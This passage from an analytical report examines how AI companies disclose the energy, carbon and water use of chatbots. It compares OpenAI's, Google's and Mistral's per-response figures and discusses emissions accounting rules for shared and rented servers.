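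Google is the proposal's biggest corporate supporter, and Microsoft also backs it. Meta and Amazon want a different system, in which a company would estimate how much fossil-fuel pollution its clean-power purchases had displaced and subtract that from its Scope 2 total. A company would get more credit for buying power from a solar farm in coal-dependent Wyoming than from one in California, which already has a lot of solar power. The displaced pollution can only be estimated, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the purchases. Gavin McCormick of WattTime says these estimates are far more reliable than those for forestry offsets, because electricity data covers almost every power plant in the world at five-minute intervals.

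The hourly rule would probably raise Google's reported emissions, based on the company's own data. Google matches 100% of its electricity with renewable purchases over the year, but Cruz reports that only about 65% of its 2025 use was carbon-free when matched hour by hour on the same grid, compared with 66% in 2024. Google supports the rule anyway, though it has also had years to prepare for it.

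Most of the dispute is about which rule would get the most clean power built. Estimating a chatbot's emissions requires a record of how much power the servers used and how dirty it was. The hourly proposal would bring market-based figures closer to that record and require companies to track their electricity by hour and place, while subtracting displaced pollution would move the figures further from it. Michael Gillenwater, who runs the Greenhouse Gas Management Institute, suggests publishing the location-based inventory alone and reporting the benefits of clean-power purchases in a separate statement. That would be the most useful option for outside estimates, although it would still produce one figure for the whole company.

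### The AI startups that publish no totals

OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI, the AI arm of SpaceX, provide some of the best-known chatbots. In the Bloomberg article *AI giants are quiet on climate in sign of post-ESG Wall Street* (2026), Raimonde and Maxwell found that as of August 2026 none of the three had disclosed its total emissions, made a net-zero pledge or published a sustainability report.

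The lack of company-wide totals from OpenAI and Anthropic matters because they would be easier to interpret than Google's. Neither startup has delivery vans or a video platform on the scale of YouTube. Nearly everything they run is AI, so a total that included rented servers would come close to a footprint for their models. It would still combine training with inference, and chatbot use with requests that businesses send through software, but it would set a much lower upper limit on a chatbot's energy use than Google's 44 terawatt-hours sets for Gemini.

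The companies gave Bloomberg rather different answers about their plans:

- **Anthropic** said it was working with Watershed, a carbon-accounting firm, to measure its company-wide footprint and to comply with California's emissions reporting law, SB 253. It had hired a Salesforce veteran to build up its sustainability reporting and advertised for a director of infrastructure and energy accounting.
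- **OpenAI** said it was coordinating with its data-centre partners ahead of the California deadline and had a sustainability steering committee. It also pointed to a commitment to build its data centres in ways that benefit local communities, including by limiting water use. It had advertised for a head of reporting on environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters.
- **SpaceX** did not respond.

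Anthropic's answer is the most concrete because it describes a company-wide measurement. OpenAI's community commitment concerns how it builds data centres, and OpenAI could keep it without publishing any emissions. Neither company promised a figure for its chatbot. The first California reports were due in November 2026, and neither company had published a carbon report before then, according to Marketplace.

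SpaceXAI's silence is notable because much of its electricity comes from gas turbines at its Colossus data centres near Memphis. If the company operates the turbines, their emissions are Scope 1, and it could calculate them from its fuel use without disputes over certificates. Anthropic pays billions of dollars to use computing capacity there, so some of Claude's emissions may also come from the turbines.

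Raimonde and Maxwell connect the missing reports to a fall in investor pressure. Funds with an environmental or ESG focus took in about $485 billion in 2021 and lost $82 billion in 2025. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has moved to scrap its climate disclosure rules, and a banking alliance for net-zero emissions has shut down. Before going public in 2019, the ride-hailing company Lyft bought carbon offsets and committed to carbon neutrality. Before SpaceX went public in 2026, it added water scarcity to the risks in its prospectus but did not address emissions, and its share sale does not appear to have suffered. Todd Cort, who teaches sustainability at Yale, asked what incentive a company has to discuss such a risk when no rule requires it and shareholders are not asking.

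Some shareholders are still asking for better climate disclosure. Jonas Kron of Trillium Asset Management, a sustainable investor, said that about a quarter of Big Tech shareholders had recently voted for it, fewer than in the early 2020s but more than before the 2015 Paris Agreement. Investors have also asked Meta to explain how its AI expansion fits its climate goals, in a proposal that PRI lists as *Report or address data center climate goals at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. One California fund manager said that European investors have not reduced their pressure at all.

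Weak investor pressure probably helps explain why the startups have felt able to wait, but it can't be the only reason, because Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta face the same American investors and still publish totals that have become embarrassing. They began when disclosure was fashionable, and stopping now would attract more attention than never having started.

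## Energy figures companies have released for single chatbot responses

Company-wide totals can't be broken down into single responses, but three AI developers published figures for one response in the summer of 2025. OpenAI gave electricity and water, Mistral gave carbon and water, and Google gave all three. These are still the best-known company figures. People often use them to rank the chatbots, even though the companies counted different things and OpenAI did not explain what it had counted.

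### OpenAI's 0.34 watt-hours

In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave the company's figures in a parenthetical remark in an essay on his personal blog. He wrote that an "average" query uses about 0.34 watt-hours of electricity and 0.000085 gallons (0.32 millilitres) of water, and compared the electricity to running an oven for a little over a second (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Altman did not say which models the figure covered, how long the average query was, when OpenAI measured it, or whether it included energy used by anything besides the accelerators. He gave no carbon figure. Sasha Luccioni, the Hugging Face researcher who led *Misinformation by Omission*, told Science News that a rigorous answer would have to be a range.

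Altman's energy and water figures work out to 0.95 litres of water per kilowatt-hour, close to the 1.15 litres that Google's data centres use for cooling. His water figure therefore probably leaves out the water that power plants consume.

Altman's "average" energy figure can be multiplied by the number of queries to get a total only if he meant the mean. Hugging Face's *What kind of environmental impacts are AI companies disclosing?* (2025), a post by Luccioni and Theo Alves da Costa, multiplied it by an estimated 2.5 billion prompts a day, so its total of about 310 gigawatt-hours a year depends on the figure being a mean.

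In *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query*, Mytton hoped that a real number from Altman would end the overestimates, though he noted that much was missing from it. He said the figure was several orders of magnitude below most media estimates. That exaggerates the gap for electricity, since the well-known 2023 estimate by the researcher Alex de Vries was about 3 watt-hours, roughly nine times Altman's figure.

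### How Google measured a Gemini prompt

Google's August 2025 paper is far more detailed. Elsworth and colleagues worked in five steps:

1. They listed every model that the Gemini app uses, including those that classify, rank and route prompts behind the scenes.
2. They found the machines running each model and recorded the power going through the machines' power supplies. They also recorded how long each machine was assigned to the model and how much of that time it stood idle.
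3. They multiplied power by time and by PUE, then added up the machines to get each model's total electricity.
4. They divided each model's total by the number of prompts it had handled over the same period, which was at least a day.
5. They ranked the models by electricity per prompt and found the one that handled the prompt halfway along the ranking. That model's average is the published "median".

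The table below breaks down the May 2025 result of 0.24 watt-hours. Its last column uses a narrower method modeled on a typical laboratory benchmark.

| Component | Full method (Wh) | Share | Narrow method (Wh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators at work | 0.14 | 58% | 0.10 |
| Ordinary processors and memory | 0.06 | 25% | not counted |
| Idle machines held in reserve | 0.02 | 10% | not counted |
| Cooling, power conversion and other overhead | 0.02 | 8% | not counted |
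| **Total** | **0.24** | | **0.10** |

The narrow method counts only the accelerators and uses only prompts from the most efficient tenth of Google's data centres, where the chips are busiest. Leaving out the other equipment lowers the figure by a factor of about 1.7, and choosing the best data centres lowers it by another factor of 1.4. Google could therefore have published a figure 2.4 times lower without misreporting any measurements. This matters for OpenAI's figure because Altman did not say what equipment it covers. If his 0.34 watt-hours covered only accelerators, Google's factor of 1.7 would put the full figure at nearly 0.6.

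Google counted the equipment whose energy use it can control. It left out the internet connections between users and its data centres, users' phones and computers, data storage and training. It also left out the data centre's internal network, which it estimated uses negligible energy for text.

For the narrow method, the table in Google's paper gives 0.02 grams of CO2e and 0.12 millilitres of water, but the text gives 0.01 and 0.15. The table's water figure is correct, because 0.10 watt-hours at 1.15 litres per kilowatt-hour comes to 0.12 millilitres. The company's announcement, *How much energy does Google's AI use?* (Vahdat and Dean, 2025), also uses the table's values.

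Energy researchers mostly welcomed Google's paper. Jae-Won Chung, who helps run a project that measures the energy use of AI models, called it the most comprehensive analysis so far (Crownhart, 2025, *In a first, Google has released data on how much energy*). But Vahdat and Dean state in a footnote that no independent third party verified the data. Hugging Face adds that outsiders can't easily repeat the measurements, because Google's TPUs lack the real-time power monitoring tools available for Nvidia's GPUs.

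### What the median hides

Google ranked its Gemini models by energy use and published the mean energy per prompt for whichever model handled the middle prompt. This is coarser than picking the middle query out of all those sent to Gemini, which is how climate and energy writer Ketan Joshi described the method in *Big tech’s selective disclosure masks AI’s real climate impact*, because Google didn't rank individual prompts. The figure includes that model's long and short prompts, but the energy used by heavier models doesn't affect it.

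A median can miss most of a service's electricity use, as a made-up example shows. Suppose 90% of prompts go to an ordinary model at 0.24 watt-hours each, and 10% go to a reasoning model that uses 30 times as much, or 7.2 watt-hours. The median is 0.24 watt-hours, but the mean is about 0.94, and the reasoning model uses about 77% of the electricity. If the reasoning model's share rose to 30% while the total number of prompts stayed the same, the service's electricity use would rise to about two and a half times its previous level, but the median would still be 0.24 watt-hours.

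The distribution of energy use across prompts is unknown, but it is skewed towards heavy use. Joshi complained that Google didn't reveal the direction of the skew, but Elsworth and colleagues write that small groups of prompts use a disproportionate amount of energy, either because they contain many tokens or because they go to models that few people use, whose servers run partly empty. Google's mean is therefore almost certainly above 0.24 watt-hours, but nobody outside the company knows by how much.

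Google chose the median because it wanted a number that represented typical behaviour and could be compared over time, and it found that the outliers changed a lot from one period to another. Those reasons are reasonable, but the energy used by a typical prompt doesn't show how much a typical user consumes. With the numbers above, somebody who sends 19 ordinary prompts and one reasoning prompt uses 11.8 watt-hours, not the 4.8 watt-hours given by multiplying the median by 20.

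In any case, Google could have published both. It already had each model's total electricity and prompt count, so the mean would have taken two sums and a division. The paper omits several other things that outsiders would need:

- the spread of energy use around the median
- the number of prompts Gemini handles
- the models behind the figure, and how many prompts each one handled
- the length, in tokens, of the median prompt and its answer
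- any figure for images or video
- a separate figure for long reasoning or very long documents

Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, told Crownhart that asking Gemini to summarize dozens of books in detail would probably take more energy than the median prompt. The study also covers only the Gemini app, so it apparently excludes the AI summaries that many people see above Google's search results without asking for them.

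When the paper came out, Luccioni stressed that it didn't include the number of prompts, which would have let researchers estimate Gemini's total energy use. She said she was really happy that Google had published the paper, but that it was no substitute for a standardised comparison of models. In a post, she and Alves da Costa argue that publishing an intensity, such as energy per prompt, without a total is widely considered greenwashing. They give the example of EasyJet, which had to withdraw British advertisements about its emissions per passenger-kilometre while its total emissions were rising.

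The greenwashing charge seems too strong for a technical paper that explains its method, but fits better when Google uses the number to reassure the public. Dean told Crownhart that people shouldn't have major concerns about the energy or water use of Gemini models. That may be fair advice for people who ask short questions, but it doesn't follow for heavy users, and a median can't show whether Gemini as a whole is a concern.

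Hugging Face, one of the critics, multiplied the median figures by an assumed 400 million Gemini users sending one query a day. It estimated annual totals of 35,040 megawatt-hours, 4,380 tonnes of CO2e and 17 million litres of water. Totals should be calculated from the mean, so the electricity and carbon estimates are probably too low for that many queries. The water total contains a separate mistake, as it matches the narrow method's 0.12 millilitres per query. Using 0.26 millilitres would give 38 million litres.

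### The fall since 2024

Google also reported that the median prompt used 33 times less energy in May 2025 than in May 2024. It attributed a factor of 23 to better models and a factor of 1.4 to busier machines.

The fall implies that the median Gemini prompt used about 8 watt-hours in May 2024. That is more than twice de Vries's figure of 3 watt-hours for an older version of ChatGPT, an estimate that people now often cite as an example of exaggeration.

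The 33-fold fall can't be attributed entirely to doing the same work with less energy, because Google lists smaller models, such as Gemini Flash, among the sources of the improvement. The method reports the average for the model that handles the median prompt, so the figure can drop suddenly when a lighter model takes over that prompt, even if the heavier models become no more efficient. Vahdat and Dean say that the quality of responses improved over the same period, so users did benefit, but the paper does not separate a shift to smaller models from other improvements.

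Carbon emissions per prompt fell by a factor of 44. Emissions from electricity fell 47-fold, and emissions from making the hardware and from Google's direct sources fell 36-fold. (*Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* mistakenly reports the 47-fold figure as a fall in energy use.) Part of the fall in electricity emissions comes from Google's clean-power contracts, which helped cut its market-based emissions factor from 135 to 94 grams per kilowatt-hour. The location-based factor fell only from 366 to 345, but emissions from electricity still fell about 35-fold by that method.

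### Google's carbon and water figures

The accounting method affects the estimate of emissions per prompt much more than the trend over time. With the location-based factor of 345 grams of CO2e per kilowatt-hour, the median prompt's total emissions, including hardware, are about 0.09 grams, 2.8 times the published figure.

The emissions figure could change further depending on where the prompt runs. The total would be 0.024 grams if the electricity emitted 58 grams per kilowatt-hour, as it did for BLOOM's training in France, and 0.164 grams if it emitted 643 grams per kilowatt-hour, as it did for OLMo 2's training.

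Shaolei Ren, who studies AI's water use at the University of California, Riverside, told Calma in *Google says a typical AI text prompt only uses 5 drops* that Google was hiding critical information. He and de Vries, now known as de Vries-Gao, both said Google should have included a location-based figure. I think they are right that the headline number needed one, although Elsworth and colleagues give both emission factors, so a careful reader can calculate it. The omitted mean is a bigger problem because readers can't work it out from what Google published.

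Ren's other main objection concerns the paper's water figure of 0.26 millilitres, which covers only on-site cooling. Calma reports that most of a data centre's water consumption is indirect, through the power plants that supply it. If that holds for Google, the full figure would be more than double the published one, but readers cannot calculate it from the paper.

Google also contrasted its 0.26 millilitres of water with estimates as high as 50 millilitres, the top of a range from a paper Ren co-wrote. Ren called the comparison misleading because his estimate includes the water power plants use. He and de Vries-Gao also pointed out that earlier estimates were averages, not medians. Both points are fair, but even tripling Google's figure would leave it far below Ren's range of 10 to 50 millilitres. The rest of the gap presumably comes from differences in models, response lengths and hardware,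 since Ren's range was for GPT-3.

Google declined to answer most of Calma's questions on the record, though a spokesperson said the company was open to submitting the paper for peer review.

### Mistral's life-cycle analysis

In July 2025, Mistral published figures for its Mistral Large 2 model from a life-cycle analysis, which adds up a product's environmental effects from the making of its equipment through to its use. According to Carbone 4's *A New Milestone for Environmental Transparency in Generative AI* (2025), the consultancy carried out the study for Mistral with support from ADEME, the French agency for ecological transition. Two other consultancies, Resilio and Hubblo, reviewed it, which is a much better check than OpenAI's or Google's figures have had.

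Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) gives these results:

- **One 400-token response** from Le Chat, Mistral's chatbot, causes 1.14 grams of CO2e and consumes 45 millilitres of water. It also depletes minerals equivalent to 0.16 milligrams of antimony, a scarce element that such studies use as a common unit.
- **The model itself** had caused 20,400 tonnes of CO2e by January 2025, consumed 281,000 cubic metres of water and depleted minerals equivalent to 660 kilograms of antimony.

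The study's wide boundary includes electricity for the accelerators, other processors and cooling, as well as the manufacture of the servers, but not users' devices. It uses the location-based method for electricity emissions. The study followed a method for AI from AFNOR, France's standards body, and the international standards for life-cycle analysis.

Mistral described the 20,400 tonnes as the footprint of training "after 18 months of usage", which is confusing because it released Large 2 in July 2024, only about six months before January 2025. Hugging Face interpreted the total as covering both training and use, and reported that Mistral had elsewhere attributed 95% of the model's life-cycle emissions to training.

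If both readings are correct, use accounts for about 1,000 tonnes, equivalent to roughly 900 million responses of 400 tokens. Training would then add about 22 grams to each response given so far, 19 times the 1.14 grams that Mistral published. That amount would fall with each further response, but the estimate per response depends heavily on whether training is included.

Mistral's 1.14 grams is closer to an average that excludes training than to the effect of adding one more user, although Mistral calls it a "marginal" impact. The figure includes a share of the emissions from making servers, which Mistral had presumably already bought.

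The most important missing figure is electricity use. If all 1.14 grams of emissions came from electricity, a response would use about 3.3 watt-hours on the average US grid and nearly 20 on the grid that powered BLOOM's training. Some of the emissions come from hardware, so both figures are too high, but the sixfold difference between them would remain.

By Mistral's figures, a response consumes about three times as much water per gram of CO2e as the model does overall, and depletes about four times as much in minerals. One explanation is that Le Chat runs on cleaner electricity than Mistral used for training. French nuclear power would fit, since it consumes water but emits little carbon. The hardware would then account for a larger share of each response's carbon, and the electricity per response would be towards the upper end of the range.

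Mistral calls the study a first approximation. Mistral had to estimate the footprint of making GPUs, which it says is a significant part of the total, because no reliable inventory exists. It also proposed requiring companies to publish a model's training footprint and its footprint per response, while leaving the ratio of use to total life-cycle impact optional. I would make that ratio mandatory too, because outsiders could combine it with the other two figures to estimate how many responses a model had given.

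### Why the three figures cannot be ranked

| | OpenAI | Mistral | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | June 2025 | July 2025 | August 2025 |
| Statistic | "Average" query, undefined | One 400-token response | Median text prompt, length not given |
| Electricity | 0.34 Wh | Not published | 0.24 Wh |
| CO2e | Not published | 1.14 g | 0.03 g |
| Water | 0.32 mL | 45 mL | 0.26 mL |
| Boundary | Not stated | Servers, cooling and hardware manufacture; no training | Servers, idle machines and overhead, with hardware manufacture in the carbon figure; no training |
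| Carbon accounting | None | Location-based | Market-based |
| Water counted | Not stated | Life-cycle consumption | On-site cooling only |
| Period | Not stated | Not stated for the response | May 2025, with 2024 averages for grid and water |
| Outside review | None known | Two consultancies | None |

Mistral's carbon figure is about 35 times Google's, but much of that gap comes from differences in method. Using location-based emissions for both companies reduces the ratio to about 12. Response length also matters. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* assumes that an output token takes about three times the energy of an input token. If the median Gemini prompt resembled the request in that paper, with 375 input tokens and 125 output tokens, a 400-token answer would need roughly twice the electricity, and the ratio would fall to about six.

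Some of the remaining difference may well reflect a real difference in efficiency. Google designs its own chips, and having far more users than Mistral makes it easier to fill large batches of requests. But Mistral counted more of the hardware's life cycle, its model may have been larger than the one behind Google's median, and the request length is a guess. Nobody outside the two companies can say which of these factors matters most.

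Whether OpenAI's or Google's chatbot uses more energy per response is equally uncertain, even though their figures of 0.34 and 0.24 watt-hours look comparable. If Altman's figure is a mean for the whole service, Google's mean could easily exceed it. If it covers only accelerators, the comparable Google figure is 0.14 watt-hours, and the gap between the two chatbots is larger than it looks. Outside estimates also differ in what they include. Epoch AI puts a 100-word message to a free chatbot at around 0.6 watt-hours, but that includes a share of the energy used to develop the model.

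Hugging Face graded the three disclosures, giving Mistral a B, Google a B- and OpenAI a D. It calls the grades subjective, but the order seems right to me if outside review counts for a lot. Google's paper is by far the most useful for estimating electricity use, which most outside calculations start from.

### Old figures and new uses

None of the three companies appears to have replaced its figure since. In 2026 Google still cited its comparison between May 2024 and May 2025 on its sustainability website, with a note that nobody had independently verified it. Google's 2026 environmental report repeats the 33-fold and 44-fold falls, according to theheartoftech's *Google’s Environmental Report Splits the AI Story in Two*. Mukherjee (2026) was still discussing Google's water figure that November, when it was a year and a half old, in *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about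 five drops*.

The figure may be out of date, since by Google's account it had changed 33-fold in a single year. Vahdat and Dean warned that it did not indicate future performance. The median prompt could now use much less energy because of better chips and models, or more if it now goes to a model that reasons at length.

Google's total electricity use grew by 12 terawatt-hours in 2025, after growing by 7 the year before. In *Google's exponential path to climate-wrecking digital bloat*, Joshi (2026) calls this the company's biggest increase ever and says it almost certainly reflects the energy demands of generative AI, though the cause can't be confirmed from a company-wide total.

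The biggest change since 2025 is the growth of agents, and no developer appears to have published a comparable figure for them. Couch (2026) notes in *Electricity use of AI coding agents* that a session with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, involves hundreds of requests, most of them longer than a median chat prompt. Multiplying Google's 0.24 watt-hours by the number of instructions a person types would therefore miss nearly all of the session's energy use.

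In The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather estimated energy use from his own agent's work history. His median prompt to the agent used about 600 times as much energy as a chatbot query, or roughly 150 watt-hours. Fast Company printed this as 150 kilowatt-hours, a thousand times higher and enough to run an average American household for five days. The 600-fold ratio shows that the unit should be watt-hours.

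Hausfather's estimate describes one person's unusually demanding work, so it is a poor guide to the average agent user. A better estimate would need data on electricity use per token from the companies that run the models. According to *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*, such data largely did not exist for the leading models as of August 2026, and the few published figures described a typical prompt across a company's whole service.

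## How shared and rented servers blur attribution

Even a company that meters every machine it owns can't directly measure the energy used by one chatbot response, because responses and products share almost everything in a data centre. The company has to use some rule to divide the total among them, a step called allocation, and reasonable rules give quite different answers from the same meter readings. If the servers are rented, the firm that runs the chatbot and the firm that runs the servers may each have good grounds for leaving the emissions for the other to report.

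### What the servers share

Requests can share a single chip. For each token a model writes, the chip has to read through the model's parameters, the numbers learned in training. With batching, one pass through the parameters serves many requests at once. The meter measures the power the chip drew for the whole batch, so anyone who wants a figure for one request needs a formula to divide it.

Formulas for estimating a request's energy use weight tokens differently. *Accounting for Purchased Artificial Intelligence Inference in Corporate Greenhouse Gas Inventories* (Llopis-Garcia, 2026) proposes a method for companies that buy AI services. It counts an input token as 0.30 of an output token, and a cached input token (one the model has already processed and stored) as 0.05. EcoLogits, a tool that software developers use to estimate the footprint of their requests, assigns energy only to output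 tokens, although both methods take their energy data from the same benchmark.

For example, one user might paste in a 10,000-token report and get a 200-token summary, while another asks a 200-token question and gets a 400-token answer. If every token counts equally, the first request is assigned 17 times as much energy as the second. With Llopis-Garcia's weights it is assigned 7 times as much, and if only output tokens count, half as much.

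A single model may also answer people in a chatbot, serve other companies' software through a paid interface, write the summaries above search results and run agents. These jobs differ greatly in length, so an average across them may not describe any of them well. A chatbot response also depends on smaller models that route and screen prompts, and *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* treats which of these to count as a less settled question than which equipment to count. If one safety model screens prompts for all of a company's products, its electricity use must also be divided among them.

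Developers use the same kinds of chips for training, research and inference, and can move some of them between jobs as demand changes. Research takes up a large share of the computing. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* cites an Epoch AI analysis in which final training runs account for a minority of developers' research and development computing. It is hard to decide which product's footprint should include failed experiments. Llopis-Garcia includes only the final training runs in the main footprint factor and reports all development on a separate line, arguing that it doesn't belong to any single model. Including all development would make the factor for a mid-sized model 1.5 to 2.9 times as large.

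Distillation makes training harder to separate from inference. A large "teacher" model generates answers that developers use to train a smaller "student". Generating those answers is inference, just as it is when the teacher serves a paying customer, but the purpose is training. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* proposes counting the emissions from generating the answers toward the student, and those from training the teacher toward the teacher. The paper compares this to recycled aluminium, whose footprint includes the energy used in reprocessing but not in the original smelting.

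That rule would reward companies for building smaller models, which the paper presents as an advantage. It could also understate a popular chatbot's emissions. If a company trained a huge model mainly to teach the small one that its users talk to, the rule would assign nearly all the training emissions to the huge model, which hardly anyone uses.

Developers also keep spare machines for busy periods, and these draw power even while idle. Google counted the energy these machines used toward the models it had assigned them to.

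Several companies may share a building. In a co-location data centre, tenants install their own servers and the owner supplies space, power and cooling. Multiplying each tenant's electricity use by the building's PUE assigns them all the same overhead per kilowatt-hour, even if one tenant's tightly packed AI servers need a different cooling system from another's storage. Marketplace reported that researchers cannot always tell whether a data centre is running AI or streaming films.

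Some shared infrastructure accounts for so little of the emissions that no rule for dividing it would change an estimate noticeably. Llopis-Garcia puts provider-side storage at about 0.11% of the emissions from serving a model and the networks outside the data centre at 0.17–0.43%. Constructing the building accounts for about 1.3% of a mid-sized model's inference footprint. The rules for dividing the emissions from research, training, spare machines and the chips themselves do matter.

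### One cluster, four answers

Suppose a company runs its chatbot and several other products on one cluster of servers. The numbers here are invented. The cluster uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a day, 250 for idle machines held in reserve and 750 for machines doing work. The chatbot uses 40% of the working machines' energy, or 300 kilowatt-hours. Each day it generates 20% of the cluster's tokens, in 2 million responses.

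| Rule | Charged to the chatbot (kWh) | Per response (Wh) |
|---|---|---|
| Working energy only, reserve left out | 300 | 0.15 |
| Working energy, plus the same 40% share of the reserve | 400 | 0.2 |
| Working energy, plus the whole reserve | 550 | 0.275 |
| Share of tokens applied to the whole cluster | 200 | 0.1 |

The highest figure is 2.75 times the lowest, with no disagreement about any measurement.

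Assigning the whole reserve to the chatbot makes sense if the company keeps those machines only to handle unpredictable surges in chatbot use, while its other products' work can wait until night. Sharing the reserve in proportion makes sense if every product would suffer without it. Dividing by tokens is the easiest, since companies already count tokens for billing, but it assumes that every token uses the same amount of energy. In this cluster, each chatbot token takes about 2.7 times as much energy as a token from the other products, perhaps because the chatbot uses a larger model.

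More metering would not settle what share of the reserve should be assigned to an average response. Switching the chatbot off for a day would save less than 300 kilowatt-hours, because the machines would still draw power while idle. Closing it for good might save as much as 550, if the reserve existed only for it. Both figures would be correct, since a temporary shutdown and a permanent one have different effects, but neither determines the share.

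A company can also mislead without reporting any false number, by using different rules for different products. If it assigned energy to the chatbot by tokens (200 kilowatt-hours) and to everything else by energy use (600), it would leave out 200 kilowatt-hours. If it assigned the whole reserve to the chatbot (550) and also assigned the other products their proportional share (600), it would count 150 twice. An outsider who sees only the chatbot's figure can't detect either problem.

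### What life-cycle standards recommend

ISO 14044, the main international standard for life-cycle assessment, sets out an order of preference for allocation:

1. Avoid it where possible, by measuring the parts of a process separately or by widening the study to include the other products.
2. Otherwise, divide according to physical causes, meaning how the inputs change when the amount of each product changes.
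3. If physical causes can't supply a rule, use some other relationship, such as the products' economic value.

When a server's energy use and emissions are divided among the services that share it, the shares have to add up to the original total. Where several rules for dividing them seem reasonable, analysts should show how much the choice changes the result.

This narrows the range for the invented cluster. A company could avoid part of the problem by giving the chatbot its own servers. If the chatbot shares servers, the preference for physical causes favours dividing the working electricity according to energy used rather than tokens. Leaving out the reserve's electricity is hard to defend, because it has to be assigned to something. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* cites guidance for the information technology sector that assigns all of a data centre's emissions to the services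 it delivers.

The estimate could still fall anywhere between 0.2 and 0.275 watt-hours. The reserve exists to handle the busiest hour, so one could divide its energy among products according to their share of demand in that hour. If the chatbot made up 60% of that demand, it would carry 150 kilowatt-hours of the reserve, and a response would use 0.225 watt-hours. This seems the most faithful reading of the standard, but it requires hourly data that no AI company publishes, and the result can swing from year to year if the peak moves.

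Idle machines are probably a smaller problem for a real chatbot than for this cluster, where they use a quarter of the electricity. They accounted for only a tenth of the energy of Google's median prompt, but Google is very large and may be able to keep its machines busier than a smaller developer can.

Economic value comes last in the ISO order, yet many customers use it. A business with no data from its supplier can multiply what it spent by an average emissions factor for the whole computing sector. Prices, however, include profit margins and discounts that have little to do with electricity. In Llopis-Garcia's comparison, this method gives 1.7 to 12.3 times the result of a physical estimate. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* gives the example of a company that spends $100,000 a year on a leading model. The estimate based on spending is 13.4 tonnes of CO2e, and the one based on tokens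 is 3.7 to 5.4 tonnes. Spending could also give too low an estimate if a provider sold its service below cost or ran it on a dirtier grid than the sector average.

The emissions from making chips and buildings also have to be spread over their lifetimes. Amazon Web Services (AWS) spreads the emissions from making a server rack evenly over six years, and those from a building over 50, so a half-idle rack is assigned the same yearly emissions as one that works around the clock. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* instead divides hardware emissions by the work the equipment does and uses time only as a fallback. The choice makes little difference to the estimate for a single response. Llopis-Garcia puts hardware at 2.8% of a mid-sized model's inference footprint, so even replacing the racks after three years would add only about 3%.

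Training emissions are much larger, and there is no settled rule for dividing them among users. Maura Hodge, who leads sustainability at the accounting firm KPMG in the US, told Raimonde and Maxwell that there was not yet a standardised way to measure these emissions. Even the period over which to spread them is uncertain. If a company replaces a model early, its training emissions should be divided among the tokens it actually served, which raises the figure per token after the fact. A customer who used the model in its first months would have been given too low a figure.

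### Who reports the power when servers are rented

Allocation divides emissions among services. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol has separate rules for dividing them among companies, based on which company controls the operations. A company reports emissions from the electricity used in operations it controls as Scope 2, and emissions from the electricity a supplier uses on its behalf as Scope 3.

Companies can choose how to define control. Under the operational approach, a company counts 100% of a site's emissions if it has "full authority to introduce and implement its operating policies" there. Under the financial approach, the treatment of rented equipment depends on the lease. Equipment under a finance lease, which is close to a purchase, counts as the tenant's, while equipment under an operating lease, which is more like ordinary rent, counts as the owner's. A third approach, equity share,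 counts emissions in proportion to the company's ownership stake.

Deloitte's *Lessee Accounting for Emissions From Leased Assets* gives the example of a company that rents cars for its employees on operating leases. Under the financial approach, the company reports the cars' emissions in Scope 3, in a category for leased assets. If it uses the operational approach and fully controls how the cars run, it reports the same emissions in Scope 1.

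The equivalent choices for a chatbot developer look like this:

| Arrangement | Who runs the servers | Where the developer reports their electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Owns the building and the servers | Developer | Scope 2 |
| Puts its own servers in another firm's building | Developer | Usually Scope 2, with the shared cooling open to argument |
| Rents a dedicated cluster for years | Often both firms, for different things | Scope 2 or Scope 3, depending on the contract and the approach |
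| Buys computing by the hour | Cloud provider | Scope 3 |

Emissions are easier to classify for a business that buys a finished AI service than for a developer with a dedicated cluster. Llopis-Garcia argues that purchases of finished services belong in Scope 3, like any other bought service, because the chips and data centre are neither on the customer's balance sheet nor leased to it. This argument is convincing for a firm that pays for tokens, but much weaker for a developer that has sole use of thousands of chips and controls what they run.

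In a working group revising the Protocol's Corporate Standard, eight of 13 members polled wanted to completely rewrite the definition of operational control, according to GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Technical Working Group, Subgroup 2, Meeting #7* (2025). Nine of 11 supported a rewrite in a follow-up survey. Members complained that the terms "full authority" and "operating policies" are vague.

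The suggestions for replacing it would assign AI emissions differently. One was to treat whoever pays the utility bills as having control, which for a rented cluster would often be its owner. Another was to choose whoever can influence the emissions most, but for an AI cluster this leads to a tie between the developer and the owner. The developer sets the amount of electricity used by deciding which models run and how hard the chips work, while the owner sets the emissions per kilowatt-hour by deciding where to put the building and what power to buy.

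In provisional views as of May 2025, most of the working group wanted to drop the equity-share approach and keep the operational control approach, but members were split on whether to name financial control as the preferred choice. As long as companies can choose between approaches, two of them can both follow the rules and produce a wrong total. The table shows who would report the electricity as Scope 2 if a developer rents a cluster on a finance lease while the owner's staff run the site and set its operating policies.

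| | Developer uses operational control | Developer uses financial control |
|---|---|---|
| **Owner uses operational control** | Owner only | Both |
| **Owner uses financial control** | Neither | Developer only |

On the average US grid, at 341 grams of CO2e per kilowatt-hour, the hypothetical cluster above would add 341 kilograms a day to the two companies' combined Scope 2 emissions if one company counted its electricity, 682 if both did, and none if neither did. In the last case, both should still report the emissions under Scope 3, but companies estimate Scope 3 or leave it incomplete more often than other parts of a report. One member of the working group advised colleagues not to focus on double counting and under-reporting, since both are unavoidable as long as companies can choose their approach.

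The Protocol's overlap between one firm's Scope 2 and another's Scope 3 is meant to give customers as well as suppliers a reason to cut emissions.

### Anthropic, OpenAI and the firms they rent from

Anthropic and OpenAI rent much of their computing from other companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and, in Anthropic's case, SpaceX. Raimonde and Maxwell point out that the two AI companies could therefore class the related emissions as Scope 3. This matters legally because California's reporting law requires companies to report Scope 1 and 2 emissions, but an appeals court has ruled against its Scope 3 requirement.

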